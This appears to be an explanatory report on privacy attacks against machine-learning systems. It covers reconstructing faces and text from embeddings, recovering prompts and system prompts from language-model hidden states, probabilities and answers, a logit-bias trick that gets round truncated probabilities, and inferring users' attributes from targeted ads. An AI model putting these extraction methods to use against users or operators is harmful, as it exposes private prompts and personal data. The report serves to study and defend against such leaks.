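Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used a public image generator that draws a face from an embedding. The generator accepts embeddings from only one recognition model, so the attacker trains a small network to convert the target system's embeddings into that model's format. To get training data, the attacker runs public photographs through both systems, which requires only the ability to submit photographs to the target. The attacker can then convert a stolen embedding and generate the face from it.

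The researchers tested the attack on photographs of 1,000 people absent from the training data. They counted a success when another face recognition system, set to wrongly accept 1% of strangers, accepted the generated face as the same person. Against one standard target, the success rate averaged 84% across four such systems and ranged from 66% to 99%. When they gave the generator the stolen embedding without converting it, the rate was 7.5%. The attack also succeeded 68% to 84% of the time against four recognition systems designed for privacy, which disguise the photograph but leave the embedding unprotected.

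Han and colleagues then attacked three methods that scramble the embedding itself. Against PolyProtect and SlerpFace, the attack's success rate fell to between 6% and 15% on three of the four checking systems, but was still 50% and 79% on the fourth. MLP-Hash gave less protection, with success rates of 55% to 82%. However, MLP-Hash is meant to scramble each person's embedding differently, and the researchers used the same random setting for everyone, so this result applies to an attacker who can train on embeddings scrambled in the same way as the victim's.

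Attackers can also recover pictures that people submit to models that handle both images and text. When several computers share the work of running such a model, each one passes embeddings to the next. In *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a participant who sees these embeddings and has a collection of similar images to learn from. They tested four families of models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout. The participant could use embeddings from the early layers to rebuild a picture in detail, piece by piece. Later layers lose much of the detail, but a generator guided by their embeddings could still produce an image with similar content. Attackers can recover text prompts from these embeddings too.

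### This person's face or a typical one

A realistic face is evidence of a leak only if it resembles the victim, because image generators can produce convincing faces without any information about that person. When Han and colleagues gave an older attack, FaceTI, only half of each embedding, it began to produce much the same face for different people. Their own attack still reproduced the general structure of each person's face.

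Even a successful attack may not recover the original photograph. Han and colleagues always had the generator draw a front portrait, whatever the pose in the original. The result can reveal what someone looks like and may fool another recognition system, but it doesn't show where they were or what they were doing in the original photograph.

Model inversion in its narrower sense starts from a chosen class rather than from the output for a particular photograph. For the class "melanoma", it produces a typical picture of melanoma, which reveals nothing about a patient who has just submitted a photograph of her skin. To show that the output for her photograph exposes it, researchers have to reconstruct an image from that output and compare it with the photograph.

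### Does a little noise protect an embedding?

An obvious defence is to add a small random number to every number in the embedding. Morris and colleagues tested this with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) on GTR-base embeddings of texts up to 32 tokens long. They scored search quality from 0 to 1 and reconstruction from 0 to 100 using BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the reconstructed text shares with the original.

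| Standard deviation of the noise | Search quality | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search loses only 2% of its quality, while reconstruction collapses. But the attacker in this test had trained only on clean embeddings and did nothing to counter the noise. Morris and colleagues warned that an attacker who prepared for it might do better.

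Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built such an attack. Their attacker never sees a clean embedding, but can query the noisy embedding model and knows that the noise is Gaussian. If the attacker doesn't know how much noise is added, ten queries with the same text are enough to estimate the amount to within about 1%.

Noise harms vec2text twice, because the corrector compares a noisy stolen embedding with a noisy embedding of the guess. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a network to clean both before the comparison. Normally, training such a network requires clean examples. They avoided this with a formula from statistics that estimates the network's error from noisy data alone. If y is a noisy embedding of d numbers, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and h(y) is the network's cleaned version, the estimate is

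‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ².

The first term measures how much the network changes the embedding. The second penalises a network that just passes the noise through. Its "div" measures how strongly each output number responds to the matching input number. For example, a network that changes nothing has a first term of 0 and a div of d, so its estimated error is dσ², which equals the average size of the noise it failed to remove.

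At a noise level of 0.01 on GTR-base, vec2text scored 13 when trained on clean embeddings and 19 when trained on noisy ones. The new attack scored 49, compared with 63 for vec2text without any noise. On a second embedding model, it scored 32, compared with 44 without noise. On GTR-base, the score of the attack trained at 0.01 fell only from 49 to 40 across test noise levels from 0.005 to 0.02.

More noise might still work, but search failed completely at 0.1, and neither paper tested both search and an attacker prepared for the noise at noise levels between 0.02 and 0.1. A system should also add noise to each stored embedding only once, because an attacker who obtained 100 separately noised copies could average them and reduce the noise from 0.01 to 0.001, a level at which even the original attack worked well.

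Noise is harder to use for protecting a language model prompt, because the model works with a separate embedding for every token. A user's device can add noise to these embeddings before sending them. Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), at the company Protopia AI, attacked this defense with a method called BeamClean. Their attacker sees the noisy embeddings and has the model's table of clean ones, but doesn't know how much noise the device added. Picking the closest table entry for each token often gives the wrong word. BeamClean also uses a language model to predict which words are likely to come next, and estimates the noise while reconstructing the prompt.

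With Laplace noise, a common type, at ε = 8.5, BeamClean recovered 86% of tokens, against 18% for picking the closest entry. In a separate test at the same ε, BeamClean recovered 60% of personal details, such as names, against 2%. With Gaussian noise at ε = 15, it recovered 74% of tokens, against 42%. These results are consistent with differential privacy, because its guarantee is weak at such large values of ε, but they show that a weak attack can make such settings look safe. Kale and colleagues conclude that developers need noise adapted to each input, but they tested only noise that ignores the input.

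Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, explain why token embeddings are so hard to hide from a provider who runs the model and tries to read its users' prompts. Embeddings of different tokens are far apart, so after a moderate amount of noise is added, each one is still closest to its original token. More noise ruins the model's answers. At a noise setting of 0.5, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 78% to 2%, yet Ye and colleagues report that this amount of noise gave almost no protection.

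### Images from confidence scores

Confidence scores are usually less useful than embeddings for reconstructing images. A classifier with ten classes gives an attacker only nine independent numbers per image, and training tends to make those numbers less sensitive to differences within a class. For example, a model can sort photographs into cats and dogs without preserving the colour of the sofa. A face recognition model, however, must preserve the details that distinguish one person from another.

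Some detail still survives. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered images, with some loss, from a classifier's logits, the raw scores used to compute its confidence scores. Exact confidence scores reveal the differences between logits, as in the bank example, so they contain nearly the same information. Rounding removes much of that information. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, most confidence scores are tiny and become zero when rounded to two decimals.

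### Models trained to leak

These limits assume that the developer trained the model only to classify. *Vicious Classifiers* (Malekzadeh and Gündüz, 2022) considers a provider who also wants to recover the user's input. The user runs the provider's model on their own device and sends back only the scores, believing that this keeps the input private. However, the provider has trained the classifier together with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the scores. The training rewards the classifier both for choosing the right class and for producing scores that the decoder can use. On six standard datasets, the provider could approximately reconstruct an input from a single set of scores, while the classifier remained almost as accurate as one trained only to classify.

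For example, suppose a health app sorts users into three risk classes. The model could always give the correct class the highest score, but set that score to 0.5 plus the user's age divided by 200. A 64-year-old would get 0.82 and a 30-year-old 0.65. The split of the remainder between the other two classes could encode a second fact, such as body mass index. Anyone looking at these scores would see an ordinary prediction. A trained classifier can learn a far more complicated encoding, spread across all of its scores.

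A user who checks only accuracy will not notice, because the predicted classes are all still correct. Running the model on the user's own device doesn't help, since the model encodes the input in the scores. Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose a way for users to tell such classifiers from ordinary ones, but a simpler precaution is to send less information. Rounding the scores to two decimals would still reveal the 64-year-old's age to within about a year. If the device sent only the hard label, the provider would learn which of three classes the user belonged to, and an accurate model could encode almost nothing else in the label.

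## Recovering a prompt from a language model's output

A health app can protect its users by returning only a hard label, but a chatbot returns a whole text. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in every layer. It uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Someone other than the user may see the hidden states, the probabilities, many answers to the same prompt, or a single answer. An attacker can recover the prompt word for word from the hidden states. A single answer usually reveals the topic, but it can reveal private details only if they affected the answer.

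### Hidden states

Hidden states reach other people when several computers run a model together, or when a phone runs the first layers and sends the results to a server. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) write in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that developers typically treat hidden states as private, as they do embeddings.

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that any two different prompts to a standard language model almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, so that hidden state identifies the prompt. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random parameters from which training starts.

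The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and measures how far apart their last hidden states are when the model has parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

where r is the hidden state at the last token. If h(θ) = 0, the two prompts collide. The model consists of smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, so h is a "real-analytic" function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out "zero everywhere" by constructing one set of parameters that separates the prompts, for example by making the last position copy the first token at which they differ. Developers start training from random parameters, and these have no chance of landing on a set with no volume. Each training step then moves the parameters by a smooth rule that can stretch or bend a region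 but can't flatten it, so the chance is still zero after any finite number of steps.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them, and it gives no minimum distance between hidden states. A developer could also create collisions on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest hidden states were 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Storing the models' weights at lower precision produced no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits.

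Even if a hidden state is unique to one prompt, an attacker still has to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called SIPIT, which requires the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in the prompt. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, from first to last, by trying candidate tokens at each position and keeping the one whose hidden state matches. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, but SIPIT needs at most about a million trials (20 × 50,257). It usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

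SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every 10-token test prompt from compressed versions of two larger models, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral-7B and nine for Llama-3.1-8B. It tolerates noise in the hidden states up to half the distance between the two closest candidates. However, an attacker who has only the last hidden state can't check one token at a time, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

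Słowikowski and Majewski ran SIPIT on 100 other prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own, slower method recovered 67% of 10-token prompts exactly in its standard setting and 97.5% when it checked more candidates. Most of its mistakes were in function words such as "the" or "of", and it recovered content words almost perfectly. These mistakes do little to protect privacy, because getting a function word wrong doesn't hide a name or a diagnosis.

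*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits hidden states is handling a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input.

### Next-token probabilities

The probabilities that a model assigns to the next token also identify the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches how to extend the theorem to these probabilities in an appendix from September 2026. The last steps of the model, which turn a hidden state into probabilities, are also smooth, so the proof needs only one set of parameters under which two prompts give different probabilities. The appendix describes how to build one.

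An attacker doesn't need the whole list of probabilities. The model computes the raw score for token i by multiplying the hidden state h by a list of weights, w_i. As in the bank example, subtracting one logarithm from another removes the shared denominator:

ln p_i − ln p_V = (w_i − w_V) · h,

where p_V is the probability of the last token in the vocabulary. Each difference is a linear equation in the numbers that make up h. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, but by one estimate its hidden state has only about 4,600 numbers. About 4,600 probabilities therefore contain as much information as the full list, and the other 95,000 add nothing.

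*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in an attack called PILS. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, so the equations give the hidden state only in scrambled form. But the scrambling is the same every time, so a neural network can learn to interpret the result. The attacker collects one compressed list for each token of the answer and trains an inverter, a second language model, to write the prompt from these lists. SIPIT wouldn't work here because the attacker sees hidden states only from the end of the prompt onwards.

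Compression makes it practical to use the probabilities from many steps of the answer instead of one. This helps because some parts of a prompt have little effect on the probabilities until later in the answer. In one example, the inverter could recover the words "felt" and "afraid" only after several steps, and "afraid" became clear when the model wrote "fear".

The table shows how often the attacks recovered the whole prompt exactly. The inverter was trained on instructions like those in the first row, but not on the other two kinds of prompt.

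| Prompts | Best earlier method, Llama 2 Chat | PILS, 32 steps, Llama 2 Chat | PILS, 64 steps, Llama 2 Chat | PILS, 32 steps, Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23.4% | 45.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| Programming requests | 16.9% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 21.6% |
| Conversations collected by Anthropic | 6.6% | 9.9% | 13.0% | 5.1% |

On Llama 2 Chat, PILS recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods. The biggest gain, from 17% to 60%, was on programming requests, but PILS recovered far fewer of the same requests from Llama 3. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes its prompts harder to recover. A PILS inverter works well only on the model it was built for. On outputs from Mistral 7B, an inverter built for Llama 2 did worse than an older method that reads only text.

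An attacker who has the model's weights can search for the prompt without training an inverter. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm called SODA that does this. SODA starts with an equal blend of all tokens at each position in the prompt, then repeatedly uses gradients to adjust the blend so that the model's output probabilities get closer to the observed ones. At every step, it also tests the prompt formed by the highest-weighted token at each position and stops if that prompt reproduces the observed probabilities. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from a random blend. The attacker has to know the prompt's length or repeat the search for each possible length.

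Skapars and colleagues ran most of their tests on TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. Given the probabilities for one output token, SODA recovered 80% of random inputs of up to 10 tokens, while the next-best method recovered 20%. SODA also recovered 96% of inputs taken from similar children's stories. The researchers recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens by running 100 searches in parallel. Success falls quickly as inputs get longer. On Qwen-2.5-3B, SODA recovered 42% of random five-token inputs but none of nine tokens, and many chatbot prompts are far longer.

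SODA was much worse at recovering private details. Skapars and colleagues tested it on 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained private details such as names, passwords and card numbers. It recovered no message in full, and found only 139 of the roughly 20,000 tokens that belonged to private details, or 0.7%, compared with 2.9% of the other tokens. A token is often only part of a name or number, so these 139 may include few complete details.

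### Why text reveals less than probabilities

Someone who reads an answer sees the tokens the model picked but not their probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time to one prompt and 61% of the time to another. The probabilities distinguish the two prompts, but a single "yes" is almost equally likely under both. An attacker would need about 26,000 answers to tell the prompts apart with a 5% chance of error, whichever prompt was used. Hu and colleagues therefore prove their result only for the full distribution of answers, not for a finite sample.

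Longer answers contain more evidence, but different prompts can still produce the same text. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to "2" (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*). Skapars and colleagues measured this ambiguity by running SODA without any probabilities on inputs of up to three tokens. When SODA had 10 tokens of output to match, 49% of the inputs it accepted were wrong, although they led to the same text. With 50 tokens, none were wrong. When SODA had the full probabilities, one token of output was enough to avoid false matches.

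### Many answers to the same prompt

An attacker who can repeatedly query a model that has a fixed hidden prompt can collect many answers produced with that prompt. In practice, this mostly exposes system prompts, the instructions developers place before every conversation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced the best-known attack of this kind, output2prompt, in 2024. It trains an inverter on sets of answers paired with the prompts that produced them, and uses about 64 answers per prompt, according to Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) in *PTP*.

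Ye and colleagues tested output2prompt and their own method, Inv²A, on 500 system prompts with eight answers each. Output2prompt recovered none of the prompts exactly and Inv²A recovered 0.4%, although the reconstructions were generally close to the originals in meaning. System prompts tend to be long and contain many separate requirements, so they are hard to recover exactly.

Answers can reveal a system prompt even when they seem to have nothing to do with it. Hu and colleagues gave a model a system prompt about loving a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then used the model's weights to search for the system prompt that made 10,000 of these answers most likely. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, but its wording differed from the original. One recovered prompt described a "highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable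 assistant with a profound love for cats", while the original began "You love cats." On average, the original prompts fitted the answers better than the recovered ones did, so the answers seem to contain more information about the wording than the search extracted.

### A single answer

A person who glimpses someone else's conversation, like the onlooker in the insulin case, usually sees only one answer. Ye and colleagues designed Inv²A partly for this situation. Their attacker runs the last layers of a shared model and has the model's weights, but sees only the answer, not the prompt. Feeding the answer directly back into the model recovers very little of the prompt. The attacker therefore trains a small network to convert the answer into a form from which the model can write the prompt. The network first learns to treat different answers to the same prompt alike, then learns from examples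 of answers paired with their prompts.

On eight sets of instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Inv²A recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly from one answer, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. GPT-4o recovered 4.3% after seeing four examples, so an attacker could match output2prompt without training a model. Inv²A did worse on the Anthropic conversations, which were unlike its training data. On four other models, it recovered between 0.8% and 6.3% of the prompts from those conversations exactly.

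Suhail and colleagues train a model to write text backwards. The target model first generates a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary. They then reverse the order of the tokens and train a new model on the reversed passages, so it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on 400 real prompts and the target's answers to them, the new model can take a reversed answer and continue backwards into the prompt. This attack, called previous-token prediction, does not need the target's weights or probabilities, but matching the prompt token by token requires the target's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

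On 100 prompts to the small model Qwen3-0.6B Chat, the reconstructions had a BLEU score of 63, compared with 41 for the best version of output2prompt. Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" score of 65, but this can't mean that the attack recovered 65% of prompts in full. A fully recovered prompt has a token overlap of 100 with the original, so the average overlap would be at least 65, but they report 64. The score may instead count individual tokens in the right position. When the answers came from Llama-2-7B Chat, the exact-match and BLEU scores both fell to 17.

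It is unclear whether training a model for chat protects its users' prompts. Suhail and colleagues recovered prompts more accurately from the chat version of Qwen than from the base version. Nazir and colleagues found that prompts were generally easier to recover from Llama 2's base version, because it often repeats the prompt word for word and chat training discourages this.

### Does a near-exact prompt contain the private facts?

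Suhail and colleagues describe their reconstructions as near-exact, but they count any prompt that leads to a similar answer as a valid solution. For one answer about competitors' prices, their model produced seven prompts, including the original, but an attacker would have no sure way to tell which one it was. That answer began by repeating most of the prompt's words. In another case, the attack recovered the name of a cosmetics brand, Semilac, which appeared in the answer. In a third, the user had asked for a trading strategy "with code", and the reconstruction left out the request for code.

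A reconstructed prompt can score well on word overlap and still get every private fact wrong. Suppose a user writes, "My name is Anna Weber and I have Crohn's disease. Which painkillers should I avoid?" An attacker recovers, "My name is Julia Braun and I have ulcerative colitis. Which painkillers should I avoid?" A chatbot could give the same answer to both prompts because both conditions are bowel diseases. The reconstruction gets 11 of the 15 words right, an overlap of 73%, which is higher than Inv²A's average of 66%, but the name and diagnosis are wrong.

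If a prompt includes the user's name, Anna, but the name has no effect on the answer, no attack on the answer's text can recover it. An attacker could still recover the name from the model's hidden states, and the name could slightly change the output probabilities without changing the words the model picks. If the answer starts with "Hi Anna", anyone can read the name without an attack. These attacks matter most for facts that shape the answer without appearing in it. For example, an answer that warns against ibuprofen and suggests asking a gastroenterologist is evidence that the user has a bowel disease, but doesn't show which one.

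To measure this risk, researchers would have to count how often an attack recovers the private fact and compare the result with guesses made without seeing the model's output. The published scores for Inv²A and previous-token prediction measure recovery of whole prompts. They probably overstate success on private facts, because a trained inverter fills gaps with text that is common in prompts. Skapars and colleagues trained an inverter on children's stories and gave it 25 tokens of output text. It recovered 29% of short inputs from similar stories, 10% of inputs from Reddit comments and 0.2% of random inputs. A surname or card number is usually harder to predict from context than the rest of a sentence, so it is more like the random inputs.

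### Withholding or truncating probabilities

A provider can release probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or release no probabilities. Skapars and colleagues tested both options against the SODA attack on TinyStories-33M, using random inputs of up to three tokens. The table shows how many inputs the attack recovered exactly.

| Probabilities released per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
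|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Truncating the released probabilities protects the prompt well when the answer is one token but poorly when it is long, because the attacker can combine a little information from each token. With 100 output tokens, releasing just the top probability for each left 69% of inputs recoverable, while releasing only text reduced this to 17%. These inputs were much shorter than real prompts and the attacker had the model's weights, so the percentages would be lower in practice. The text-only figure also depends on the model always picking the most likely token, which deployed chatbots usually don't do.

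Users can also get around truncation if the interface has a setting called logit bias, which raises the score of a chosen token before the model picks one. An attacker can find the smallest increase that makes a given token the top choice, and that increase equals the gap between its log probability and the original top token's. Repeating this for a few thousand tokens yields everything PILS needs. Nazir and colleagues note that providers can block the attack by removing logit bias, which some but not all had done by 2025. The attack works only while the attacker can query the model with the hidden prompt in place, so it threatens system prompts, including any personal data a developer has put in them, more than a question another user asked once.

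Providers can also make the output text less informative, but the methods tested so far either do little or make the answers worse. When Ye and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, from 0.5 to 2.0, Inv²A's BLEU score fell only from 35 to 30. Adding noise inside the model's first layer hindered the attack more, but the setting they considered a reasonable balance still lowered the BLEU score of the model's own answers by about 8%.

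Commercial interfaces from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek still return probabilities to developers on request, according to documentation cited by Skapars and colleagues. The OpenAI Playground, a web page for trying out models, can also display them next to the text. These probabilities reveal nothing new if only the person who wrote the prompt sees them. But if an app developer logs them or passes them to another company, the recipient could try to recover prompts that the log leaves out. Skapars and colleagues advise providers to restrict access to probabilities and to cover their storage and transmission explicitly in agreements about user data.

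## What recommendations and advertisements reveal about their recipient

A recommender system uses a private profile of what a user has watched, played or bought to choose films, songs or products, and an advertising system chooses ads in much the same way. The screen shows only the chosen items, but the choice depends on the profile, so anyone who sees the items can infer things about the user. The observer could be a colleague looking at a shared screen, or the maker of a browser extension that can read every page the user opens.

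### A guess from two ads

Suppose 20% of a website's users are retired. In a typical week, the site shows an ad for river cruises to 12% of its retired users and 3% of the others, so a retired user is four times as likely to see it. An onlooker who knows nothing else about a user starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the user is retired. Seeing the cruise ad on the user's screen multiplies those odds by four, which makes them even, or 50%. If the onlooker then sees an ad for hearing aids, which the site shows to 10% of retired users and 2% of the others, the odds rise to 5 to 1, or 83%.

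Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, writes this rule with logarithms, so that each observation adds one term:

ln(final odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(q₁(y₁)/q₀(y₁)) + ln(q₁(y₂)/q₀(y₂)) + …

Here q₁(y) is the probability of observation y for people who have the attribute, and q₀(y) is its probability for everyone else. For the two ads, the sum is −1.39 + 1.39 + 1.61 = 1.61, the logarithm of 5. Evidence from many weak observations can add up this way, and privacy budgets add up over repeated releases for the same reason.

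The rule assumes that the ads are independent once the attribute is known, but real ads often aren't. If the site shows both ads to anyone it classifies as over 60, the second ad adds little information to the first. Suppose that among users who have seen the cruise ad, 40% of retired users and 20% of the others also see the hearing-aid ad. The second ad then only doubles the odds, and the onlooker ends up 67% sure that the user is retired instead of 83%.

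An onlooker also has to estimate percentages such as the 12% and the 3%. Researchers used to do this by training a classifier on thousands of people whose attributes they knew. A language model can already roughly estimate who buys cruises and hearing aids, so an onlooker who uses one can skip the training.

### Profiles from Facebook ads

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested this on real ads from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers installed a browser plug-in that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds. The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, which the researchers used as the correct answers. After filtering, the data covered 435,314 ad views by 891 people between 2021 and 2023, or about 490 per person.

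The imagined attacker runs an ordinary-looking browser extension, such as a coupon finder, that needs permission to read web pages. It could read much more than ads, but Chen and colleagues argue that app-store reviewers are more likely to notice an extension that collects whole pages or browsing histories.

The attack has three stages, and the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for all of them:

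1. The model looks at each ad and writes a caption, a list of categories, and the brands, products and places it mentions.
2. It reads the descriptions of all the ads from one browsing session, guesses six attributes of the user, and writes a short explanation.
3. It reads the explanations from all of a user's sessions and makes a final guess.

The researchers did not train the model on any volunteers' answers. They compared its final guesses with a baseline that always picks the most common value in the Australian population, according to the census or, for party preference, an election survey. The table adds a stricter baseline, calculated from the volunteers' questionnaires, that always picks the most common value among the volunteers.

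| Attribute | Most common in the population | Most common among volunteers | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.5% | 63.5% | 74.9% |
| Age bracket | 20.8% | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Education | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Employment | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Party preference | 3.1% | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| Income bracket | 9.3% | about 17% | 9.1% |

The ads clearly revealed age and gender. The model predicted the correct age bracket, out of seven, twice as often as either simple guess. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.85 brackets, compared with about 1.6 for always guessing 45–54.

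The model did far better than the population guess on party preference, largely because that guess was the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 3% of the volunteers supported. Someone who always answered "Labor" would have been right 37% of the time, nearly as often as the model. However, an attacker wouldn't know that the volunteers leaned towards Labor, and the model had some success at telling supporters of different parties apart. Its macro F1, a score that gives each party equal weight however few supporters it has, was 24%, against 16% for random guesses based on the election survey. The ads therefore contained some political information, but not enough to identify most people's party. Adding a description of Australian society to the prompt raised party accuracy only to 41.6%.

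The model could not pinpoint income. Its average error was 2.7 brackets out of 12, against 3.1 for the population guess.

### One session at a time

An average session contained about seven ads. Across all 63,864 sessions, the model correctly predicted gender from one session's ads 59% of the time, employment 48%, education 43%, party 35%, age 20% and income 10%. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing, which is a weak baseline.

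They also asked six people to guess the same attributes for 100 sessions, chosen to match the make-up of the whole sample. These six saw the ad images, while the language models received the written descriptions. The last column again shows the share of volunteers with the most common answer.

| Attribute | Human judges | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
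| Gender | 74% | 60% | 76% | 75% | 64% |
| Age bracket | 22% | 30% | 31% | 30% | 21% |
| Education | 34% | 47% | 46% | 51% | 42% |
| Employment | 38% | 51% | 51% | 53% | 42% |
| Party preference | 25% | 32% | 25% | 31% | 37% |
| Income bracket | 9% | 6% | 11% | 8% | about 17% |

With only 100 sessions, differences of a few points could be chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on gender, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. All three models did better than people on education and employment. On party and income, both people and the models did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can build a useful profile without tracking someone for long. That seems fair for gender, and to a lesser extent for age, education and employment, but a single session reveals little about politics.

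Running the attack on 100 sessions with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about 18 cents and took 138 seconds. A human judge needed two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour, so the model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster. An attacker could use the model to analyse every session in the study for about $114.

The volunteers were atypical Facebook users. Three-quarters had a university degree, 35% supported the Greens, and all of them used Facebook on a computer with the plug-in installed. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to people who use only phones, other countries or other platforms.

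### Why banning sensitive targeting leaves the signal

In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped advertisers from selecting audiences by sensitive interests, including health causes, sexual orientation, religious practices and political beliefs. But Facebook still predicts who will respond to each ad and shows it mostly to those people.

Suppose a company advertises a blood-sugar monitor to all adults. Most of the early clicks come from people with diabetes, so the delivery system starts showing the ad to users who behave similarly. Before long, the ad reaches mainly people with diabetes, although nobody selected them. An onlooker can then treat the ad as evidence that the person seeing it has diabetes. A ban on targeting by health condition weakens that evidence only if it brings the chances of seeing the ad closer together for people with and without diabetes.

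In Chen and colleagues' data, poorer and more vulnerable groups saw more gambling ads, and exposure to alcohol and political ads varied with age and gender. They cite several earlier audits that found such differences even when advertisers chose neutral settings.

Advertisers can still choose categories closely related to the banned ones. Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2026), in *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises*, found that Meta still offered targeting by household income, US postal code, the age range of a user's children, interests and behaviour.

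### What advertisers learn from their own campaigns

An advertiser knows whom it asked the platform to reach and how the campaign performed, though it doesn't normally see anyone's screen. Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, showed that this information could be enough to reveal a private fact about one person. She wanted to find the age of a friend who had hidden it from everyone on Facebook. Korolova knew that the friend was the only woman at her workplace who had gone to a particular college. She ran five identical ads aimed at women with that workplace and college, changing only the target age, from 33 to 37. Facebook's report showed views only for the ad aimed at 35-year-olds, which was the right age. The experiment cost a few cents, and the friend didn't have to click on anything. Korolova used the same method to find the sexual orientation of a woman she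 was not connected to on Facebook.

Facebook changed its system in July 2010, a week after Korolova reported the problem. She wrote that the change made the attacks much harder but still possible in principle. In *Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) showed that advertisers could still target a specific person, who wouldn't know that nobody else saw the ad.

Larger audiences protect individuals better, but the advertiser still learns about the group. Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025), in *Making Sense of Private Advertising*, describe a company that shows busy people two ads for meal kits, one with a toddler and one without. If the toddler ad sells more kits, the audience probably includes many parents. Differential privacy can hide whether any one person bought a kit, but it is designed to preserve findings about groups, and the advertiser can then apply the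 finding to individual members. Hogan and colleagues prove that every advertising system that is even minimally useful leaks some information about its audience, because advertisers pay partly to find out who responds to what.

Some platforms also tell advertisers who responded. Kieserman and colleagues ran ads on TikTok in December 2025 and on Facebook and Instagram in January 2026. TikTok showed them the names and photographs of the two people who commented, but not of the person who liked the ad. Facebook identified all four people who reacted. Instagram identified who wrote 10 of 11 comments and who left 8 of 14 reactions, including some people with private accounts. TikTok and Meta both say publicly that they don't give advertisers such information. The researchers aimed their ads at all US adults, so they learned nothing sensitive about these people. If they had targeted low-income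 parents of toddlers, they would have learned the probable family situation and income of each person named.

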